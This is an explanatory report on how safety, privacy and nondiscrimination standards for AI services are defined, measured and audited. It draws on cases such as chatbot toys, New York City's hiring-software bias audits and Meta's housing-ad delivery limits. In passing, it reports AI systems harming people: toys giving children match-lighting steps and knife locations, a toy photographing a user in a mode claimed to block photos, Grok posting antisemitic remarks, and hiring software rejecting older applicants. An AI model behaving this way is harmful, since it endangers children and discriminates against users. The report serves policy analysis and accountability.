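# Safety, privacy and nondiscrimination standards for deployed AI services

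## What a standard for an AI service must specify

Many laws and proposals require that AI services offered to the public be safe, respect privacy and not discriminate. An AI service is an AI system in use, such as a chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants or a taxi that drives itself. Neither a company nor an inspector can test whether a product is safe until somebody has decided what to measure, what result is good enough and who does the measuring. A standard is a document that settles some or all of those points. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) argues that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, separates requirements, written with "shall", from guidelines, written with "should" or "may". Guidelines alone do not give a company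 rules that it can comply with or break.

### The service and the model

An AI service includes a model, the trained program that turns a question into an answer or an application into a score. It also includes the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block some inputs and outputs, stored data, tools such as web search, and the organisation that runs the service. Whether the service is acceptable depends on these parts together and on who uses it.

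The same model can be acceptable in a chatbot for adults and unacceptable in a toy for young children. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 toy report. A stuffed panda made by GoLabs gave a researcher step-by-step instructions for lighting a match and a ten-point list of places to look for knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). An adult who asks a general-purpose chatbot how to light a match wants those instructions. One plush bunny marketed for ages 3 and up could connect to OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. Amazon made a similar distinction in late 2026 when it removed children's chatbot toys from its website but left AI companions for adults on sale, as Giella reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*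 (2026).

A service can also change while its model stays the same. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI blamed an outdated instruction mistakenly included in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If xAI's account is right, a test of the model alone would have missed the fault.

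Even in ordinary operation, the way a model is accessed and configured affects its score. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 401 questions through both ChatGPT's public web page and the API, the interface other companies use to build the model into their own products. Each question was asked three times by each route with web search on and three times with it off, for a total of 4,812 responses. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, the model answered 88.5 percent correctly through the API and 85.9 percent on the web page with search off. With search on, the scores fell to 80.6 and 84.4 percent, respectively. On BBQ, a test for social bias, the two routes differed by two to three points, too little to rule out chance. Repeating the questions changed the answers to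 some of them, 21 percent in the worst condition.

These gaps are modest, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for a long conversation. But if a standard had set the SafetyBench pass mark at 85 percent, the same model would have passed by either route with search off and failed by either route with search on. A standard must therefore specify the configuration it covers and which changes require a new test. Businesses that build on another company's model may find this hard to comply with because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, they have no control over the supplier's updates.

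Responsibility for an AI service is often split between a provider, which builds or supplies the AI system, and a deployer, which uses it on customers, applicants or citizens. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides duties between the same two roles. If a software firm sells a tool for ranking CVs and an employer uses it on job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. A duty is of little use unless it falls on a party that can carry it out. The software firm knows how it trained the tool, for example, but only the employer knows which applicants it hired.

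Toymakers often buy their AI models from another company. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that PIRG concluded leading AI companies do little to police the developers who pay for their models. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) recounts that OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of a teddy bear that talked to researchers about sex and matches, but only after PIRG had reported the problem.

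### From a word to a test

Seven links connect a word such as "safe" to a verdict on a particular service. Food hygiene has all seven, and the table shows them for England's rule on chilled food, as it applies to a café.

| Link | What it settles | Chilled food in a café |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What must hold | Food stays cold enough to stop dangerous bacteria from multiplying |
| Measure | The number that stands for the requirement | The temperature of the food in degrees Celsius |
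| Threshold | The value at which the business passes or fails | 8 °C or below |
| Test procedure | How to obtain the number | Place a clean, calibrated probe in or between the packs, wait for a steady reading, repeat on several items |
| Evidence | The record that supports the verdict | The café's temperature log and the inspector's own readings |
| Auditor | Who checks | A food safety officer from the local council |
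| Consequence | What follows a failure | Advice, a formal notice to improve, prosecution or closure |

Temperature is only an indirect measure of the risk of food poisoning. A chicken can carry salmonella at 4 °C, while a sandwich that spends an hour at 12 °C usually harms nobody. The English rule makes some allowance for this by letting a café display food above 8 °C for a single period of up to four hours. Temperature is still a useful measure because a long line of research links it to the growth of bacteria, whereas nothing comparable links a chatbot's SafetyBench score to the number of people it harms.

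People can also disagree about which measure to use. US courts use software called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in every group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) concludes that an audit needs a quantifiable specification before it starts. Without one, two auditors can reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

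Choosing the threshold is a decision about values, and the bodies that write technical standards hesitate to make it. NTIA describes standards that provide ways to measure risk but don't specify when the risk becomes unacceptable. Such standards stay useful for a long time, but a company can fully comply with one and still have unacceptable risks. The same gap appears in a UK government guide that matches published standards to the questions that arise in a bias audit. For the question of whether some bias is acceptable, the guide lists the same two documents that it lists for methods of measuring bias. One of them is a technical report, a type of document that contains information but no requirements.

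Chatbot toys currently have a measure and a consequence but no agreed threshold linking them. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews media for families, judged 27 percent of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. It is an open question whether 5 percent would be low enough, or 1 percent. Amazon now wants brands to get approval before they sell AI toys and to meet "additional safety and privacy requirements". Rachel Franz of Fairplay, one of the groups that had asked for the toys' removal, told Giella that how the approval will work is still unclear.

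### Outcome standards and process standards

An outcome standard sets the result a service must achieve, as the 8 °C rule does. A process standard sets the steps its maker must take. In the café, those steps would be writing down where food could become dangerous, training the staff, checking the fridge every morning and logging the reading.

Outcome standards come closest to what the public wants, and they let the maker find the cheapest way to meet them. But they depend on a measure that people trust, and they tempt companies to design products just to pass the test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road.

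Rare harms cause a different problem because detecting them takes large samples. If an auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's traffic and finds no harmful answers, a common rule of thumb puts the upper bound on the true rate at three divided by the number of conversations sampled. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, up to 3,000 could still be harmful. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 conversations with no harmful answers.

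Process standards work where no trusted measure exists, and they apply before any harm occurs. A regulator can order a provider to list foreseeable harms, test for them, keep records and answer complaints without knowing what score would count as safe. But a company can complete every step and still sell a dangerous product. Food law sets standards for both processes and results, so a café needs a written plan and a cold fridge. NTIA finds that leading commentators also favour AI audit standards that cover both processes and outputs.

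### Safety, privacy and nondiscrimination

As a working definition, a service is safe if the harm it causes to users and other people stays within an accepted level, both in normal use and in misuse the provider could foresee. This leaves open which harms count. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a survey of how researchers test software that produces language, includes both harm to individuals, such as encouragement to suicide or dangerous medical advice, and harm to society, such as help for hackers or terrorists. A chatbot that refuses to help hackers may still give bad advice about medicines. The safety of a real service also depends on who is using it and for what, but most safety tests put isolated questions to a model with no particular user in mind, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025).

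The definition must also specify a baseline for acceptable harm. This could be no harm at all, the harm a competent human would do in the same job, or the harm people would suffer without the service. A carelessly chosen baseline makes the requirement easy to meet. Miko, which makes a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, told Giella that the robot outperforms leading general-purpose AI models in the company's own child-safety tests. Those models were not designed for young children, so outperforming them is a low standard.

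For safety, unlike ordinary quality, a service's worst answers matter more than its average one. From this, *NLG Evaluation* infers that testing before release will almost certainly not be enough and that somebody will have to monitor the service in use. Vadlamani and colleagues say that regulators have written at least some numerical rules for fairness, whereas much work on AI safety relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

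A service respects privacy if it collects, uses and passes on personal data only in ways that the law allows and that the people concerned have agreed to or could reasonably expect. Personal data is information relating to a person whom somebody has identified or could identify. The main ambiguity is whose data the requirement protects:

- People in the training data may never have heard of the service. The danger for them is that the model repeats their records to a stranger.
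- Users confide in the service directly. For them it matters who stores the conversation, for how long, and which other companies receive it.
- Third parties come in when users mention them or talk near a microphone. They have usually agreed to nothing.

Each group needs its own test. According to Daily Voice, PIRG found that a toy rocket from Curio and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, which would include those of visiting friends and grandparents. The Ropet toy also photographed a researcher while its Minor Mode was on, which Ropet claims prevents new photos. An auditor who checked only whether the model leaked its training data would have missed both problems.

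Nondiscrimination concerns protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Discrimination can take two forms. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer's software deducts points from every application by a woman. Disparate impact is using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another. For example, software that deducts points for any two-year gap in employment applies the same rule to everyone, but women lose more points because they more often leave work to raise children.

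The requirement can therefore mean equal treatment or equal results, and a provider may be unable to deliver both. Removing the applicant's sex from the data does nothing about the penalty for career gaps. Adding points for women would even out the results, but it would itself be disparate treatment. (Dropping the penalty avoids the dilemma in this case, at the price of whatever the employer hoped to learn from the gaps.)

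Disparate treatment and disparate impact also require different tests. An auditor can test for disparate treatment by changing the sex on an otherwise identical application and seeing whether the score changes. To test for disparate impact, the auditor has to compare results across whole groups, and so must know who belongs to each group. That information is often sensitive personal data, so nondiscrimination can conflict with privacy. Under the UK government's fairness principle, AI systems should not "discriminate unfairly against individuals", but this wording does not settle whether to judge treatment or results.

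### Who does the checking

In an audit, someone checks a service or its maker against stated criteria and reports the result. A provider's own staff can do this. They know the system best, but their employer wants it to pass. A paid third party has an outside view but usually sees less of the system and depends on the client for its fee. A regulator can have legal power to demand documents and to punish, which gives its findings more force than a consultant's report. Vadlamani and colleagues also include researchers, civil society groups and users among auditors, though these mostly have to work from the outside by trying inputs and observing the outputs. How much access each kind of auditor needs and how independent it must be are both disputed.

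Miko defended its robot by citing three of these sources: its internal benchmarks, its kidSAFE+ COPPA certificate, and PIRG's report, which Miko said had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. They measure different things. COPPA is the US law on children's online privacy, and compliance with it has no bearing on what a toy tells a child about knives.

California and New York have banned certain chatbot toys for children without waiting for a better test. California has banned the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 1, 2027. New York's five-year ban on certain chatbot toys for children 12 and younger takes effect on February 22, 2027. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced the California bill, called the California ban a pause that allows time to get the protections right.

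## Hiring tools: New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias audits of commercial hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that it was the first jurisdiction in the world to do so. The audits check for disparate impact using a number based on a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, when employers chose staff with paper tests and interviews.

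### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that neutral rules can also violate this law, even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both kept out Black workers more often than white ones.

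Enforcement agencies then needed a way to decide which gaps to investigate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, and three other federal agencies agreed on a method in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate.

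Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. They generally do not treat a higher ratio as such evidence. However, a ratio above 0.80 can still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If a ratio below 0.80 is based on very few people, it may not count.

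A ratio below 0.80 does not by itself make an employer liable. The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". In a Title VII lawsuit, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The Guidelines call for the employer to support this defense with a validation study, which might show that people who score well on a test do the job better. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

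### When chance explains the gap

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. Suppose three employers use software to choose whom to interview:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 (50%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 0.72 | Below | 2.3 |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | Below | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.90 | Above | 7.1 |

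The last column compares each gap with the gap that luck alone would typically produce. If the software ignored sex, every applicant would have the same chance *p* of selection, which the auditor estimates by pooling men and women. The two selection rates would still differ by luck. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*w*)) for *m* men and *w* women. For the first employer, *p* is 136/300, or 0.453, and the standard error is 0.061. The gap of 0.14 is 2.3 times as large. Luck would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if that probability is under 5 percent.

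The second employer has the lowest ratio but the weakest evidence of bias. If 13 of its 30 applicants were chosen at random, three or fewer would be women about one time in four. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80. The third employer passes comfortably, yet it selected 500 fewer women than it would have at equal rates, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a billion times.

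In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) found that the four-fifths rule often signalled adverse impact even in simulations where the underlying groups did not differ. Raghavan and Kim (2024) conclude that the rule flags some practices that don't deserve scrutiny and misses others that do.

A significance test, by contrast, can flag a very small gap when the sample is large. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 50 and 49.5 percent differ by more than two standard errors, although the impact ratio is 0.99 and few people would call the difference important. An auditor therefore needs the ratio to judge the size of a gap and the test to judge whether chance could explain it. Raghavan and Kim add that significance tests share some of the four-fifths rule's limits because they also compare only how often each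 group gets the good outcome. Neither method measures whether the software picks people who can do the job. Measures based on error rates come closer, but they require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. Changing only the name on a résumé is a way to test for disparate treatment instead.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, issued final rules in April 2023 after two delays. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

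The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the software selects applicants, or its scoring rate if the software scores them. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group rate to get the impact ratio, and does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer posts a summary on its website, including the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

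Employers must also tell candidates that the software will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but employers do not have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

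Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.30, keep using the software and still comply with it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the city hoped that publicity would also help job seekers avoid biased software and push employers to buy fairer software. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe a different approach in Illinois, where amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, ban discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice of its use.

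The scoring rate has a further weakness because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, and the published audit would show only that figure. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15 percent for men and 5 percent for women, a ratio of 0.33.

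### Traits and groups outside the audit

The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), research by Groves and colleagues attributes the omissions partly to industry lobbying over the rules. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case over biased hiring software, which had automatically rejected older applicants, a bias that a Local Law 144 audit would not have measured.

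Adding disability to the audits would take more than another row in the table, because a single selection rate for all disabled applicants could hide problems that affect only some of them. A timed video interview, for example, might screen out an applicant who stammers but cause no trouble for one who uses a wheelchair.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which in practice often excludes Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. A group's percentage of the data is a poor guide to whether it is too small to measure. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor may leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable rate. The 2 percent threshold does not let an auditor leave out ten women in a pool of 30, even though ten people are too few for a reliable rate.

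Many applicants decline to state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits they collected were missing some of this information, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. They calculated the best and worst cases to see how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

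Suppose the software selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the software rejected, the women's rate falls to 30 percent and the ratio to 0.60. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio rises to 1.27.

Across the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. This overstates the danger, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because the applicants with missing demographic data are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

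### How many employers published audits

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, or commissioned one and kept it private for fear of lawsuits. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Employers have an incentive not to publish, since a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines and a published ratio could help the person suing.

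Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry survey, more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all of it scores or selects people. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although audits are required annually.

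In the 13 distinct published reports that Wright's team analysed, 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.80. In the larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. Both can be true because a report typically contains dozens of ratios, and with that many comparisons, a low ratio for a smaller group may be due to chance. The published audits are also a self-selected sample, since employers with bad results have more reason to keep them private.

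The data behind the ratios varied even more. An auditor may pool records from many employers that use the same software, so the audit on a company's website may contain little or no data from that company. When there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the rules allow test data, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not measure how the software treats real people. The impact ratio uses the most selected group as its denominator, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of audits reported at least one that did.

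Auditors have complained about these conditions too. In interviews for a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues, they reported trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the loose rules let bad actors choose flattering data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) note that the rules let an auditor exclude certain periods from the historical data as long as the choice is public. The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the software and interpret the results. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the choice of groups among the problems their own audit firm met.

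Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers gave up the software altogether in response to the law. It is hard to say whether applicants gained from this, because no law makes employers publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters.

### Enforcement by the city

The city's enforcement depended on complaints, and job seekers who never learn that software scored them have little reason to complain. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When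 they phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

The companies had the same duties in both reviews, so the results differed because of how the reviewers checked compliance. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including proper routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

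In 2026 the department gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, names algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring software. These changes make fines for missing audits more likely but don't guarantee them. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires further research on how such tools affect employees.

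### The federal dispute over disparate impact

While the city promised tougher enforcement, the federal government was abandoning disparate-impact liability, the idea behind the audits. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to end it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped enforcing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

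The fullest case against disparate-impact liability is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). This Justice Department office, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, argues that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal results. It reasons that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit have a reason to balance their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination.

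Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results violated Title VII. The office also objects to the burden of validation. It counts 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation in the Guidelines, depending on the type of study.

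The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer could defend a practice by showing that it was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

Defenders of disparate impact can point out that Congress wrote the claim and the employer's defence into Title VII in 1991. Under that provision, liability depends on what a practice causes and whether the job requires it, and the text does not mention intent. Defenders can also reply that the law already punishes the racial balancing that the office fears, as *Ricci* shows. The office answers that New Haven felt pressure to discard the exam even though it would probably have won a disparate-impact suit. That answer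 has some force, especially for a numerical threshold. As Wright and colleagues observe, employers and software developers have strong reasons to aim for 0.80.

However, they can raise the ratio without favouring anyone by dropping an input such as career gaps if it does not predict job performance. Adjusting scores by race or sex would also do so, but Congress banned this in 1991.

An intent test also works badly for software, because a program that learns from past hiring decisions can penalise women even if nobody at the employer or the developer intended it, and perhaps without anyone noticing. Under the office's reading, the employer would usually need to show only that the software was helpful. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's sole Democrat, cited the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" when she objected to the agency's decision to stop disparate-impact investigations, according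 to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

The office's opinion does not bind the courts. Workers can still sue under Title VII, as a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* stressed. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. The other agencies that adopted the Guidelines could keep applying them.

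A second repeal affects New York's audits more directly. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, had argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Critics replied that the agency was giving up its means of finding patterns of bias (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). Local Law 144 takes its list of groups from that report, so the city may have to write its own list.

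Local Law 144 does not depend on the federal disparate-impact theory, since it requires employers to publish disparities without forbidding them. But the EEOC, the agency with the power to investigate a bad ratio, has stopped doing so. The published audits are now useful mainly to job seekers and their lawyers.

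## Housing advertisements: Meta's court-supervised limits on unequal delivery

Meta agreed with the US government to limit disparities in the delivery of housing ads on its platforms Facebook and Instagram, whereas New York City requires employers to publish their disparities but does not limit them. Under the settlement, which a federal court supervised until June 2026, a fixed share of the ads had to stay within a fixed gap in delivery by sex and estimated race. An outside firm had to check the figures every four months.

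### How a neutral ad reaches an unequal audience

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status (mainly having children). ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. In 2019 the company removed some targeting options for housing, employment and credit ads, according to *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022), a notice on Meta's developer website.

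A landlord who chooses no audience by sex or race can still get a lopsided one, because Meta decides which eligible users see the ad. Whenever there is space for an ad on a user's screen, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

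Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click to show an ad for a flat, and the ad's quality score is worth 1 cent. Meta's software predicts a 3 percent chance that a certain woman will click and a 2 percent chance that a certain man will. The ad is then worth 7 cents in her auction and 5 cents in his. If the best rival ad is worth 6 cents in both auctions, only the woman sees the ad for the flat.

Competition between advertisers can skew delivery even when the platform predicts that an ad is equally relevant to each group. If shops bid heavily for women's attention, a landlord with a small budget will mostly reach men. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that both such market effects and Facebook's predictions of relevance skewed its ad delivery. An ad's budget and content each contributed significantly to the skew, even when the advertiser chose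 highly inclusive targeting.

### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, after an investigation by the federal housing department, and the court approved a settlement within a week. Meta denied liability. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

Given Meta's size, the changes to its ad system mattered more than the fine. For housing ads, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected traits. It also had to keep active housing ads in a public library, where people can search for ads that Facebook never showed them.

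The main change was a new Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts delivery while an ad runs. The settlement made Meta responsible for this adjustment rather than landlords, who do not control delivery and cannot see how the system changes their bids. It left the numerical targets to later negotiation and would have expired within months if the two sides had not agreed on them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported in a joint letter to the court that the two sides had agreed, which extended the settlement to June 27, 2026.

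### Measuring and closing the gap

The VRS works in four steps:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience: users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It measures a sample of about 6,000 of them.
2. It calculates each group's share of all the ad impressions that these users received in those 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad to one user, so heavy users of Facebook count for more.
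3. It calculates each group's share of the housing ad's own impressions.
4. It compares the two sets of shares and changes the ad's bids to bring them closer together.

The settlement calls the difference between the two sets "variance", although it is not the variance that statisticians use. If *e* is a group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and *d* is its share of the housing ad's impressions, then:

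gap = ½ × the sum of |*e* − *d*| over all groups

For example:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 60% | 15% | 18% | 7% |
| Housing ad | 52% | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| Difference | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 18. The formula halves this sum because it counts each shifted impression twice, once for the group that gains it and once for the group that loses it. The gap is therefore 9 percent, meaning that Meta would have to move 9 percent of the impressions between groups to match the eligible audience.

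The VRS reduces a gap by multiplying the bid in individual auctions. If too few men are seeing the flat, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the ad's value in the man's auction from 5 to 7 cents, and he sees it. The system can also lower bids, which reduces the gap without showing the flat to anyone new. For example, a multiplier of 0.8 in the woman's auction cuts the ad's value to 5.8 cents, so she no longer sees it.

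The software that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, and predicts which change will shrink the gap, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It does not receive the user's sex or race.

### The targets

The standard limits the gap for each ad and sets the share of ads that must stay within that limit. Meta had to meet the targets in stages. By April 2023, for example, 72.2 percent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a gap of 10 percent or less by estimated race, and by the end of that year the required share rose to 81.0 percent. The table shows the final targets and the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served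 as outside reviewer.

| Gap | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

In its public statement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), the department concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the gaps. The letter to the court does not explain why the requirement is 81 percent rather than 75 or 95.

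A limit of 10 percent gives little protection to small groups. If Black users make up 10 percent of the eligible audience and the ad reaches none of them, the gap is exactly 10 percent and the ad is within the limit. The impact ratio that New York's auditors use would be zero. The ad would exceed the 5 percent limit, but 39 percent of the larger ads are allowed to do so.

The targets are also based on the audience the advertiser chooses. If a landlord advertises only in an area where nearly everyone is white, the VRS is designed to match that audience. The targets cover only two of the seven traits in the complaint, so an ad that rarely reached disabled people or parents could still meet the targets.

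### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the area where a person lives, roughly a postal district. For each group, the method multiplies two numbers:

- the group's share of people with that surname
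- the group's share of the area's residents, divided by its share of the national population

It then scales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

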